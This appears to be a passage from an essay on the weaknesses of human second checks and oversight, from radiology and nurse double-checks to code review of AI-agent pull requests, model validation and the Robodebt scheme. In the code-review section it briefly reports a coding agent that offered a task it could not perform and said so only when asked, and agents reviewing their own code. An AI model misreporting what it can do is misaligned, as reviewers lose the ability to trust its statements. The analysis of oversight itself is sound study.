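A radiologist who sees the AI system's opinion first may end up confirming it. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment discussed in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They gave radiologists category suggestions for mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25%, and the very experienced about 45%. Experience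 therefore helped but didn't fully protect them from wrong suggestions. The experiment was small and contained many more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false annotations as unremarkable seven times out of 30, compared with 19 times when they saw the same scans without them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is weak evidence that experts are immune to the effect, because the study had so few readers and the experts in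 the mammogram experiment were not immune.

Trainees can also classify a case correctly and then act on the wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had categorised a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow an incorrect AI estimate in 19.4% of such cases. An organisation that audits only the classification would miss this. At the insurer, a colleague might correctly write "sudden burst" on her review form and still let the refusal go out.

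The MASAI researchers let radiologists see the risk scores, hoping that a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm and a high one would make them look harder. Lång and colleagues conclude that this did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate stayed the same. But that rate does not count the cancers a radiologist misses by relaxing at a falsely low score. The later figures on interval cancers are better evidence, and they show no sign of a large problem. The radiologists were also willing to overrule the system, recalling only 39% of the women it placed in the highest risk group. However, Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely too heavily on AI once researchers have declared it safe in studies.

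### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals also ask two nurses to check many medicines before a patient receives them, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for double reading. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. This is a difference of about one error per 1,160 medicines, and the study's researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons it covered had not defined independent checking or examined whether nurses did it. The intensive care study itself, however, attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking.

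One likely reason for the weak results is that nurses rarely make the second check independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, describes observational research by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or behaviour primed the second, for example by telling her what dose to expect. These primed checks did not significantly reduce errors, although a hospital that counted signatures would have recorded them as compliant.

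*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, helps explain how this happens. The wards were short of staff and time, and the nurses were often checking the same medicine for the same child as the day before. One saw no need to repeat the whole process because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably correct nearly every time. Another said that staff had asked the children's service to drop the requirement for oral medicines, and that it had refused. On the wards, the second check looked like a performance at best, and the interviews suggested that the policy served the organisation's need for control more than the nurses' professional concerns.

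In a properly independent check, the first nurse prepares the dose and says nothing about it. The second works out from the original order what the patient should receive and compares this with the prepared dose. She looks at her colleague's check only after finishing her own. This takes longer, so a hospital might do better to require it for a few dangerous drugs than to collect two signatures for every medicine. The *Oncology nurses* study reports similar advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which recommends using double-checks judiciously and in a standard way.

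### Two people and a bribe

Companies and governments also use two-person approval, often called the *four-eyes principle*, to prevent dishonesty, because bribing two officials should be harder than bribing one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with a standard laboratory game about corruption and found more corrupt behaviour when two people had to decide together. In the messages the pairs exchanged, arguments about maximising profit dominated and crowded out concern for others.

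In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the pair on the other side of the deal, so that two people had to decide whether to offer a bribe. This made no difference when participants played only once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they changed different sides of the deal. Both were laboratory games in which nobody risked a job or a prison sentence, so they are a poor basis for abolishing two-person approval in a purchasing department, but they are a reason not to assume that a second approver makes people more honest.

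The second official in a corrupt pair may get a share of the bribe, whereas a second radiologist gains nothing if a tumour goes unnoticed. Hiding the first person's verdict from the second removes one source of shared mistakes, but it doesn't remove a shared interest. If the insurer pays two handlers a joint bonus for closing files quickly, each has a reason to approve whatever the other has done, even if they work in separate rooms.

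### The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification

The EU's AI Act requires two-person verification in one area, high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

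Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system to spot banned supporters, and it matches a visitor to someone on the list. Two trained members of staff must each confirm the match before the stadium turns him away. If either disagrees, the stadium can't act on the match, so the rule needs no arbitrator. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy, and it protects people against false matches. It doesn't help catch banned supporters whom the system fails to recognise, because staff review only the matches it makes.

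The wording reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance company, exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. This is a large exception because it covers the settings where a false match can do the most damage, including arrest or a refused asylum claim.

The rule is also vague about independence. "Separately" presumably means that one person can't confirm for both, but Article 14(5) does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It also states that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. But a log showing that two people confirmed a match a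 minute apart wouldn't show whether the second had compared the faces or trusted her colleague. The Westbrook study suggests that, on a busy day, she is more likely to have trusted her colleague.

Even if two reviewers never speak to each other, both will have seen the match that the system proposed. A system that searches a large database returns the faces most similar to the one on camera, so its false matches will often be lookalikes who could fool people too. The stadium could make the second check more independent by showing the second reviewer the camera image beside several similar faces, without revealing which one the system chose or what her colleague decided, and letting her choose none of them. Article 14(5) doesn't require this, and a stadium where both reviewers just clicked to approve the match could probably still claim to comply.

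## Code review when AI writes the code

Software teams keep much fuller records of their second checks than stadiums or hospital wards do. When one programmer reviews another's work, the review system normally stores the comments, approvals and corrections, often in public. AI systems now write most of the new code at some firms, so these records show what happens to a peer check when the amount of work to check suddenly grows. They are much less useful for measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

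### From a proposed change to a merge

A programmer who wants to change a shared program works on a copy and then submits a *pull request*, a proposal that shows every line she wants to add or remove, usually with an explanation. Automated tests run the changed program on prepared examples and compare the results with the expected ones. A reviewer reads the change, comments on particular lines, and either approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, someone *merges* the change, making it part of the shared program. If it causes trouble later, the team can *revert* it, which restores the earlier code.

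Suppose an insurer wants its claims software to send every claim of €5,000 or more to a senior handler. A programmer gives the job to a *coding agent*, an AI system that can edit files, run tests and open a pull request by itself. The agent writes a rule for claims *above* €5,000 and two tests, which use claims of €4,000 and €6,000. Both tests pass, but they can't expose the mistake because the agent based them on the same misreading. A reviewer who knows the insurer's policy might ask what happens at exactly €5,000. Reverting the change six months later would fix the software but wouldn't recall the claims already sent to the wrong handler.

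Code review between colleagues of equal standing is a horizontal check. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews and focus groups in which Alami and colleagues found that peer review can turn one programmer's responsibility for code into the team's shared responsibility. This was harder when a language model did the reviewing, because programmers normally answer to each other and a model doesn't answer to anyone.

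Code review was well regarded before coding agents arrived, but its record was mixed. Research cited by Rahman and colleagues linked wider review coverage and participation to the quality of software after release, and found that review helped teams detect defects and share knowledge. However, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 paper titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. Many reviews were also brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals, so the habit of approving changes after a glance predates AI.

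### How often a person reviews an agent's change

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. Each project had at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The study then compared agents' pull requests with people's within the projects that had both.

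| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, the same projects | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

A person left a visible review on only one agent-written change in six (first row), but the type of project seems to matter more than the type of author. In projects that had both agents' and humans' changes, people took part in reviewing the two kinds about equally often. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Some of those projects may well have had one programmer who directed the agent, read the result and merged it without writing anything down. Duma and colleagues could not see such silent reading, so they counted every pull request without comments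 as unreviewed.

The human reviewers' role also depended on who had written the code. Of the 12,975 agent-written pull requests that were reviewed, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in 31%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 40.34% at one point, but its counts show 31%.) In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people alone reviewed 8% of the reviewed changes by agents and 25% of those by humans.

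In those projects, about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a failed test may have read the code closely or only seen that the test failed. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so the 30% in the table includes some very light checks.

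### What human and AI reviewers contribute

AI agents also review code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares them with human reviewers, using 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 public projects from 2022 to November 2025. Agents started 56% of these conversations.

People exchanged 11.8% more comments when they reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's. They may have examined the agent's code more thoroughly, or they may have had to repeat themselves. In one conversation of 16 turns, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the pull request was, the agent replied that it could not create one. The reviewer ended by complaining that it should have told him before offering.

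Programmers adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions (88,011 compared with 25,673), so programmers adopted about 14,500 from each group. They also had to read or ignore some 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt.

Some of the unadopted suggestions identified real problems. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had drawn a reply and found that 29% were incorrect. In another 24%, the programmer fixed the problem in a different way. The adoption rate understates what AI reviewers notice because it leaves out real bugs for which the reviewer proposed a clumsy fix. It can also overstate it, because a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion just to close the conversation.

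Of the suggestions that a language model classified as dealing with defects, programmers adopted about 5,500 from AI reviewers and 330 from people. These figures are the closest the study has to a count of defects.

That comparison makes the AI reviewers look better than they are. Human reviewers often point out a defect in plain words or as a question, without writing the replacement code, and nobody checked whether each adopted suggestion fixed an important fault.

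More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects, whereas 31% of people's comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author was removing a component. The question about a claim of exactly €5,000 is of this kind, because it depends on knowing what the insurer wanted. When people reviewed agents' code, the share of such comments was only 17%, perhaps because they doubted that the agent could answer.

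In a small group of 928 conversations, an agent reviewed code that an agent had written, and in 94% of these it reviewed its own work. Reviewers built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so a team that relies on this arrangement gets less from the second check than a reader of its records would expect.

### A firm that doubled its output

Company data can show what happens when an employer demands more code, which data from public projects can't. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests within twelve months. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

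| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

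People were probably doing more reviewing than before, although the percentages make it look as if they had stopped. If the earlier shares applied in early 2025, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests at that time. For every 100 pull requests then, there were later 310, and people commented on about 65 of them. This increase roughly matches the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes she approved without comment roughly doubled.

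Over the same period, the pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The company's reviewers could read only a fairly fixed amount of code carefully, and the extra code went to AI reviewers or was approved without comment. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

The company set a target for merged pull requests, which measured the faster output but not the thinner review. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a human reviewer. This seems sensible, although a target for comments would probably produce many pointless ones. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers.

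Public projects can also protect their reviewers by turning strangers away. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 294 projects in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. A firm can't turn away its own engineers, so someone has to review their changes.

### Whether more bugs get through

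Comments, approvals and merges measure activity. A merge shows that a person or an automatic rule accepted a change, which is weak evidence of quality when the acceptance process has become more lenient. To find out whether review still works, researchers have to look at what happens after the merge.

At the company, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For example, a rule that misroutes claims of exactly €5,000 could stay in the software for years without anyone reverting it.

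Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared how often code changes by agents and by people introduced bugs. They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people from popular public Python projects, matched by project and period. They then searched for later changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", and used a standard algorithm to identify which earlier change had introduced the faulty lines. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or slightly less often. The difference was statistically significant in only one of four periods, and it was tiny.

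The tracing method is too unreliable for this result to show much. In an earlier test by other researchers, only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of the changes that had. Such errors make two groups look more alike than they are. If 10% of people's changes and 15% of agents' changes introduced a bug, a method with this accuracy would flag about 17% of people's changes and 20% of agents', so a 50% higher bug rate would appear as a small difference.

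The comparison also covers only merged changes, which had already passed whatever review they got. Projects merged an estimated 43% to 84% of agents' pull requests, depending on the agent, and about 85% of people's. Reviewers may have rejected the agents' buggiest work, in which case similar bug rates after merging would suggest that review worked. They may equally have rejected working changes that nobody wanted. Agents also did a lot of documentation and other well-defined work, where bugs are presumably rarer.

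The two studies also differ on speed. In the public projects, agents' changes were merged slightly faster than people's. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size. Neither result can safely be applied to the other setting. The public data also end in November 2025, so they cover older agents than firms use now.

A firm could learn more about its code reviews by recording who reviewed the change that caused each serious incident and whether that reviewer left a comment. After a year or two, it would have some idea of which reviews had failed, but it would still need to plant errors to find out how many faults its reviewers catch.

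### What reviewers say they look for

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. With AI-written changes, respondents were also more likely to rely on working through the critical cases themselves and less likely to treat the tests as sufficient.

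Many respondents were concerned about who would answer for the code. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29% to pause the review when AI had written the change, compared with 15% when a person had. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, also draws on 239 practitioners. It reports that reviewers want a limited change, a reason that fits the project, checks beyond the automated tests, and a named person who will look after the code once it is merged (an "actor", in Bovens's terms). The reviewer has to supply whatever is missing, and the paper calls this extra work *reviewability debt*.

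Some public projects have turned similar expectations into rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Most of these policies allowed AI-assisted work, about half required contributors to disclose it, and roughly three quarters required a person to be involved.

Reviewers may not behave as they say they do, especially when they are busy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the code as written by a human or by AI had no detectable effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. General distrust of AI may therefore offer little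 protection against long, plausible but incorrect changes, and keeping changes small could help more than labelling them.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon has become the best-known example in arguments about who should review AI-assisted work, although the facts are in dispute. The Financial Times linked outages at the company to AI tools and reported that Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to sign off on changes. Amazon blamed a December 2025 incident on access settings. It said it had added mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems customers use), but called the reports of new approval rules false.

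The two explanations of the December incident are partly compatible, since an AI tool can only damage a live system if somebody has given it enough access. Amazon's account is more persuasive if an engineer with the same access could easily have made the same mistake, and the newspaper's if an engineer would have stopped to ask. Outsiders cannot see the internal logs that might settle this.

Even so, the dispute helps compare what a peer and a senior reviewer could each catch. If the cause was overly broad access, an ordinary code review by either might have missed it, because access settings often sit outside the code that a pull request shows. A peer who has to approve access to production is better placed to catch the problem. She can ask what the tool is about to do and why it needs a live system, and she can refuse before anything happens. But she sees one request at a time, so she may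 not realise that every engineer's tools have the same excessive access.

A senior engineer responsible for several teams is more likely to notice that pattern, and she may have the authority to change the settings for everyone. But she will notice it only if she looks at the settings, which a rule about signing off code doesn't require. Her sign-off would be more useful against a different fault, such as a change to one service that overloads another, because she may remember the last time it happened. An equally experienced colleague with no authority over the author could help in the same way.

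Senior engineers also have limited time. At the rate He and colleagues observed, five engineers would produce about 220 pull requests a month, or roughly ten every working day, about nine of them AI-written. A senior engineer who had to sign off on all of them alongside her own work would probably approve many without reading them closely. Requests for access to production should be much rarer in a well-run firm, so a peer has a better chance of examining each one properly if she can see the commands the tool would run.

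## Managers, risk teams, internal audit and boards

A senior engineer who must approve every change, as Amazon reportedly required, has more authority than a peer but no more time. The people above her have still more authority but see even less of the work. The arrangement at the invented insurer might look like this.

| Level | What it sees | How often | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | Files sent for approval, plus a sample | Daily and monthly | A single letter |
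| Risk or validation team | Test results, monthly totals, handlers' objections | Before launch, then monthly | Use of the system for some claims, if the insurer gives it that power |
| Internal audit | Procedures, logs, validation reports | About once a year | Nothing directly, but it reports to the board |
| Board committee | A few pages of summary | Quarterly | The whole system, or the career of the executive in charge |

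### What a manager's signature covers

A manager can approve a single case or the use of a whole system. If the insurer makes her approve every refusal above €1,000 and there are 400 a month, she has about 20 to review each working day. Reading them properly, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours a day, so she will probably read only the system's one-line reason and sign. An article on Mondaq, a website for lawyers' commentary, describes a reviewer who is allowed to reject any output but has several hundred to clear by the end of the day. The reviewer's practical authority depends on her time and her employer's support as well as her permissions.

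The insurer's one decision to approve a system covers 10,000 recommendations a month for as long as the insurer uses it. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, points out that a system's role can change while its paperwork stays in order, for example when the provider updates it, someone connects it to a new source of data, or staff come to defer to it. A tool bought to summarise claims might end up deciding them. She recommends treating important updates and new connections as possible reasons to reopen the approval.

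Providers update their systems often, so a full review each time would be expensive. The insurer could instead run the same few hundred settled claims through the system after every update and reopen the approval if the answers change. This test would catch a new fault in how the system handles rust, but somebody would still have to check whether handlers have stopped opening invoices.

### The three lines

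Large companies usually divide oversight into three lines. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the Institute of Internal Auditors' standard version of this model to companies that develop and deploy AI.

The first line runs the activity and manages its risks. Schuett gives this job in an AI company to research leads and product managers, with an executive at the top. The second line supplies expertise and challenges the first, and normally includes the risk, legal and compliance teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board. At the insurer, the claims department is the first line, even though an outside developer built the system.

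Which line a team belongs to depends on what it does. Schuett puts lawyers in the second line if they only advise, but in the first if they are responsible for ensuring that the company complies with the law. He also advises big technology companies that already have a risk team against setting up a separate one for AI, because each team might assume that the other was dealing with a problem.

He expects the three lines to help mainly by finding risks that nobody manages, exposing practices that work only on paper, and giving the board information that hasn't come through the executives. He acknowledges that these arguments rest on plausibility. The structure became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and critics have had many failures to study since. They argue that the first line is rewarded for taking risks, that the second line is too close to the first and often knows less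 than it does, and that extra layers create a false sense of security. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

Schuett replies that these are faults in how companies apply the model and don't discredit the model itself. This is fair, but if the model works only when a company sets it up well, an outsider learns very little from knowing that a company has three lines. It is more useful to know what the second line needs in order to challenge the first.

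### Effective challenge

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

- **Incentives.** Validators should generally not have built or used the model, or have a stake in its approval. Their pay and appraisals should reward critical work.
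- **Competence.** They need technical skill and familiarity with the business. Someone who understands statistics but has never read a plumber's invoice might miss the corrosion fault.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and a boss with enough standing to get problems fixed. The guidance suggests looking for actual cases in which a bank changed a model because of validation.

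A model's users are a poor substitute for validators because, the guidance warns, they tend to challenge results that hurt them and accept those that help them. At the insurer, wrongly refusing a claim saves the claims department €4,200, while wrongly paying one costs it money. If managers investigate only the unexpected results that cost money, they could mistake the corrosion fault for good performance.

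The 2011 guidance divides validation into three parts: examining the model's design, monitoring it in use, and comparing its output with actual outcomes. A buyer often can't see inside a supplier's model, so the guidance suggests relying more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and observing the effect. The insurer's validators could spend an afternoon submitting 50 settled burst-pipe claims twice, with and without the plumber's remark about corrosion. If adding the remark changes the recommendation from payment to refusal in most of them, they have found the fault.

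Monitoring should also include *overrides*, cases in which a user rejects the model's output. The handlers in the earlier example caught only 20 of the 200 corrosion refusals, which failed the other 180 customers. But if the validators sorted all 371 of that month's objections by reason, 20 about corrosion would be hard to overlook. Overrides could therefore reveal systematic faults even when handlers miss most of the individual errors, provided that somebody reads the objections together.

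The 2011 guidance is no longer in force. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced on 17 April 2026 that they were replacing it (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of effective challenge, which still calls for much the same qualities: expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. However, much of the guidance around this principle is now looser.

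| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, with less expected of small ones | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| If a bank ignores the guidance | Examiners long treated it as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

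Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a typical credit-scoring model. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for them. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

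Excluding fast-changing technology from detailed guidance is defensible, since a rule written in April could be out of date by autumn. But it leaves banks with the least guidance from this source on the systems they find hardest to understand. Neither version ever bound the insurer, because it isn't an American bank. The insurer could still adopt the three conditions, since they don't depend on how a model works.

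### Internal audit and the board

Internal auditors should check that validation is done properly, not repeat the validators' tests. Under the 2011 Federal Reserve and OCC guidance, they checked whether validation happened on time, whether the list of models was complete, and whether the validators had the right incentives to report problems. Auditors who had helped to validate a model were not supposed to assess the overall framework, because they would have been assessing their own work.

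Schuett cites research from other industries in which people complained that internal auditors arrived too late or sided with the managers they were meant to examine. He thinks both problems depend on how a company sets up its audit team.

Most members of a board's audit committee work part-time and rely on executives for information. Internal audit gives them another source. A board has powers that nobody below it has, such as replacing a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety, but it can only act on what it knows. A quarterly report that reads "AI system approved, all reviews complete" gives a director nothing to question. She would learn more from seeing how many refusals the insurer later reversed, the main reasons for the reversals, and which decisions the system has begun to influence in the past year.

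### The case for going up, and its weak points

A superior can compare hundreds of cases and has the authority to change the system and reopen old claims. When something goes wrong, a regulator or a customer can identify her and demand an explanation. This is Bovens's hierarchical answer to the problem of many hands.

Distance from the work weakens this oversight, because a director who has never read a claim file can't tell whether claims are being refused correctly. She doesn't need to if someone competent and independent has read some of the files and can reach her. This safeguard fails if the validators read nothing but the supplier's brochure and the auditors only confirm that the validators signed off.

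Bad news also gets lost as reports move up the hierarchy. A handler tells her manager that the system "keeps getting pipes wrong". The manager reports "some user concerns", and the board reads that adoption is on track. Letting auditors report directly to the board helps because it bypasses the managers with the most to hide, but it doesn't help if nobody recorded the handler's complaint.

The remaining objection is that superiors approve written policies without checking what happens in practice. The Mondaq article offers a useful test by separating the *stated control*, which is what a policy promises, the *operating control*, which is the arrangement that carries it out, and the *evidence* that it happened. "A person reviews every refusal" is a stated control. It operates only if the handler can see the invoice, has time to read it, and can overrule the system without being punished for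 slowness. A log of clicks is poor evidence that these conditions are met. Auditors have long made similar distinctions, so a board has no excuse for accepting the policy as proof that the control works.

### Robodebt

Managers, lawyers, ministers and outside watchdogs oversaw Australia's Robodebt scheme, yet it ran for about four years. It used automated rules, not machine learning. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and claimed back any benefit that the averaged income seemed to rule out.

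Suppose a student earns $13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the next 13. If the employer reports that she was employed for the whole year, averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 in every fortnight, including those for which she truthfully declared no income. The law required the department to use her actual fortnightly income.

Before the Robodebt scheme, officials compared the same kinds of records but used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. After its full launch in September 2016, the scheme sent 20,000 notices a week.

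People noticed the fault early and repeatedly. The table draws mostly on the same overview. The entry for the assistant director comes from *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), and the entry for Colleen Taylor comes from The Canberra Times.

| When | Who raised a concern | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An assistant director at Human Services, about the lack of testing with legal and other experts | A director agreed but felt too short of time to hold the proposal back |
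| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services | Their warning reached two ministers in February 2015, then vanished from the proposal for Cabinet |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service | The government defended the scheme |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | She wrote to the head of her department, got nowhere, and resigned in July |
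| During the scheme | Members of an appeals tribunal | The department followed their orders in each case and otherwise ignored their reasoning |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors, in draft advice | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government settled a court case and gave up relying on averaging alone |

The second row is the clearest example of filtered reporting. On 20 February 2015, the Minister for Social Services signed a document stating that the plan would need a change in the law, and agreed that officials should work on it. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so fundamentally in that time.

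The scheme also had a stated control, which was that recipients could go online and correct the figures. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Officials sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number. They then launched the full scheme without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, 76% of the people processed online had debts based on averaging, so anyone who checked could have seen that the control mostly wasn't operating.

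The bankers' three conditions help explain why so many warnings achieved so little. Taylor was close to the work and plainly competent. When the secretary of her department told staff that nothing had changed in how it assessed income, Taylor replied that the secretary was being "misled", The Canberra Times reports. But her only influence was the chance that her letter would persuade someone. The lawyers of 2014 were also competent, but no better able to insist. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at Social Services supplied advice supporting averaging as a last resort, but cited no law or court decision. The Commission found the in-house legal teams "compromised", according to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023).

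The Commonwealth Ombudsman was independent of the departments but depended on them for information. They first gave him only the favourable advice. When he pressed, they gave him the 2014 advice with an explanation that the Commission found untrue. His 2017 report did not question whether averaging was legal. The Commission found that this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", the Canberra Times reported. Ministers then cited the report against critics. A failed check can do more harm than having no check, because it gives others a reason to stop looking for problems.

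Two people finally ended the practice by taking the government to the Federal Court. The department tried to end the first case by recalculating the woman's debt to zero. In November 2019 the government settled the second and accepted a declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

Robodebt is evidence both for and against hierarchical oversight. Junior staff and in-house lawyers noticed the problem, but only people with authority could stop the scheme, and for years those people wanted the savings. Another level of approval inside the departments would probably have approved it too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) instead recommended several ways to help concerns reach people with authority. These include attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, finalising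 draft advice within three months or recording why not, giving frontline staff better ways to comment, and having senior officials spend some time in frontline jobs. These recommendations are sensible, though a minister determined to ignore advice can presumably do so whether it is final or still a draft.

### A supervisor who added the error

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers from a large firm over citations that ChatGPT had invented. A partner had added them while reviewing a colleague's draft, and neither man looked them up before the colleague filed the document. The head of their practice group, whose name was also on the filing, missed them too, and it was the opposing lawyers who found them.

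The error entered the document during senior review. Whatever a senior person adds at the end may get no check at all, because people expect juniors to make the mistakes and seniors to catch them. A junior colleague has little reason to suspect a senior's additions. The firm had already warned its lawyers about AI, but that was only a stated control. The easiest operating control would have been a rule that whoever files a document opens every case it cites, including any that a supervisor added.

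Opposing lawyers are almost ideal validators because they want to find mistakes, they know the law, and a judge will listen to them. Few organisations face similar scrutiny. The burst-pipe customer has the same incentive to find mistakes, but she doesn't know how the insurer reads its policies and nobody there has to listen to her. The case can't show how often supervision in law firms fails, because a false citation that a partner catches before filing never becomes a court case.

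### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a pattern in accidents involving automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the system. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447, after which attention fell more on the pilots than on how the automation had shaped what they knew and could do.

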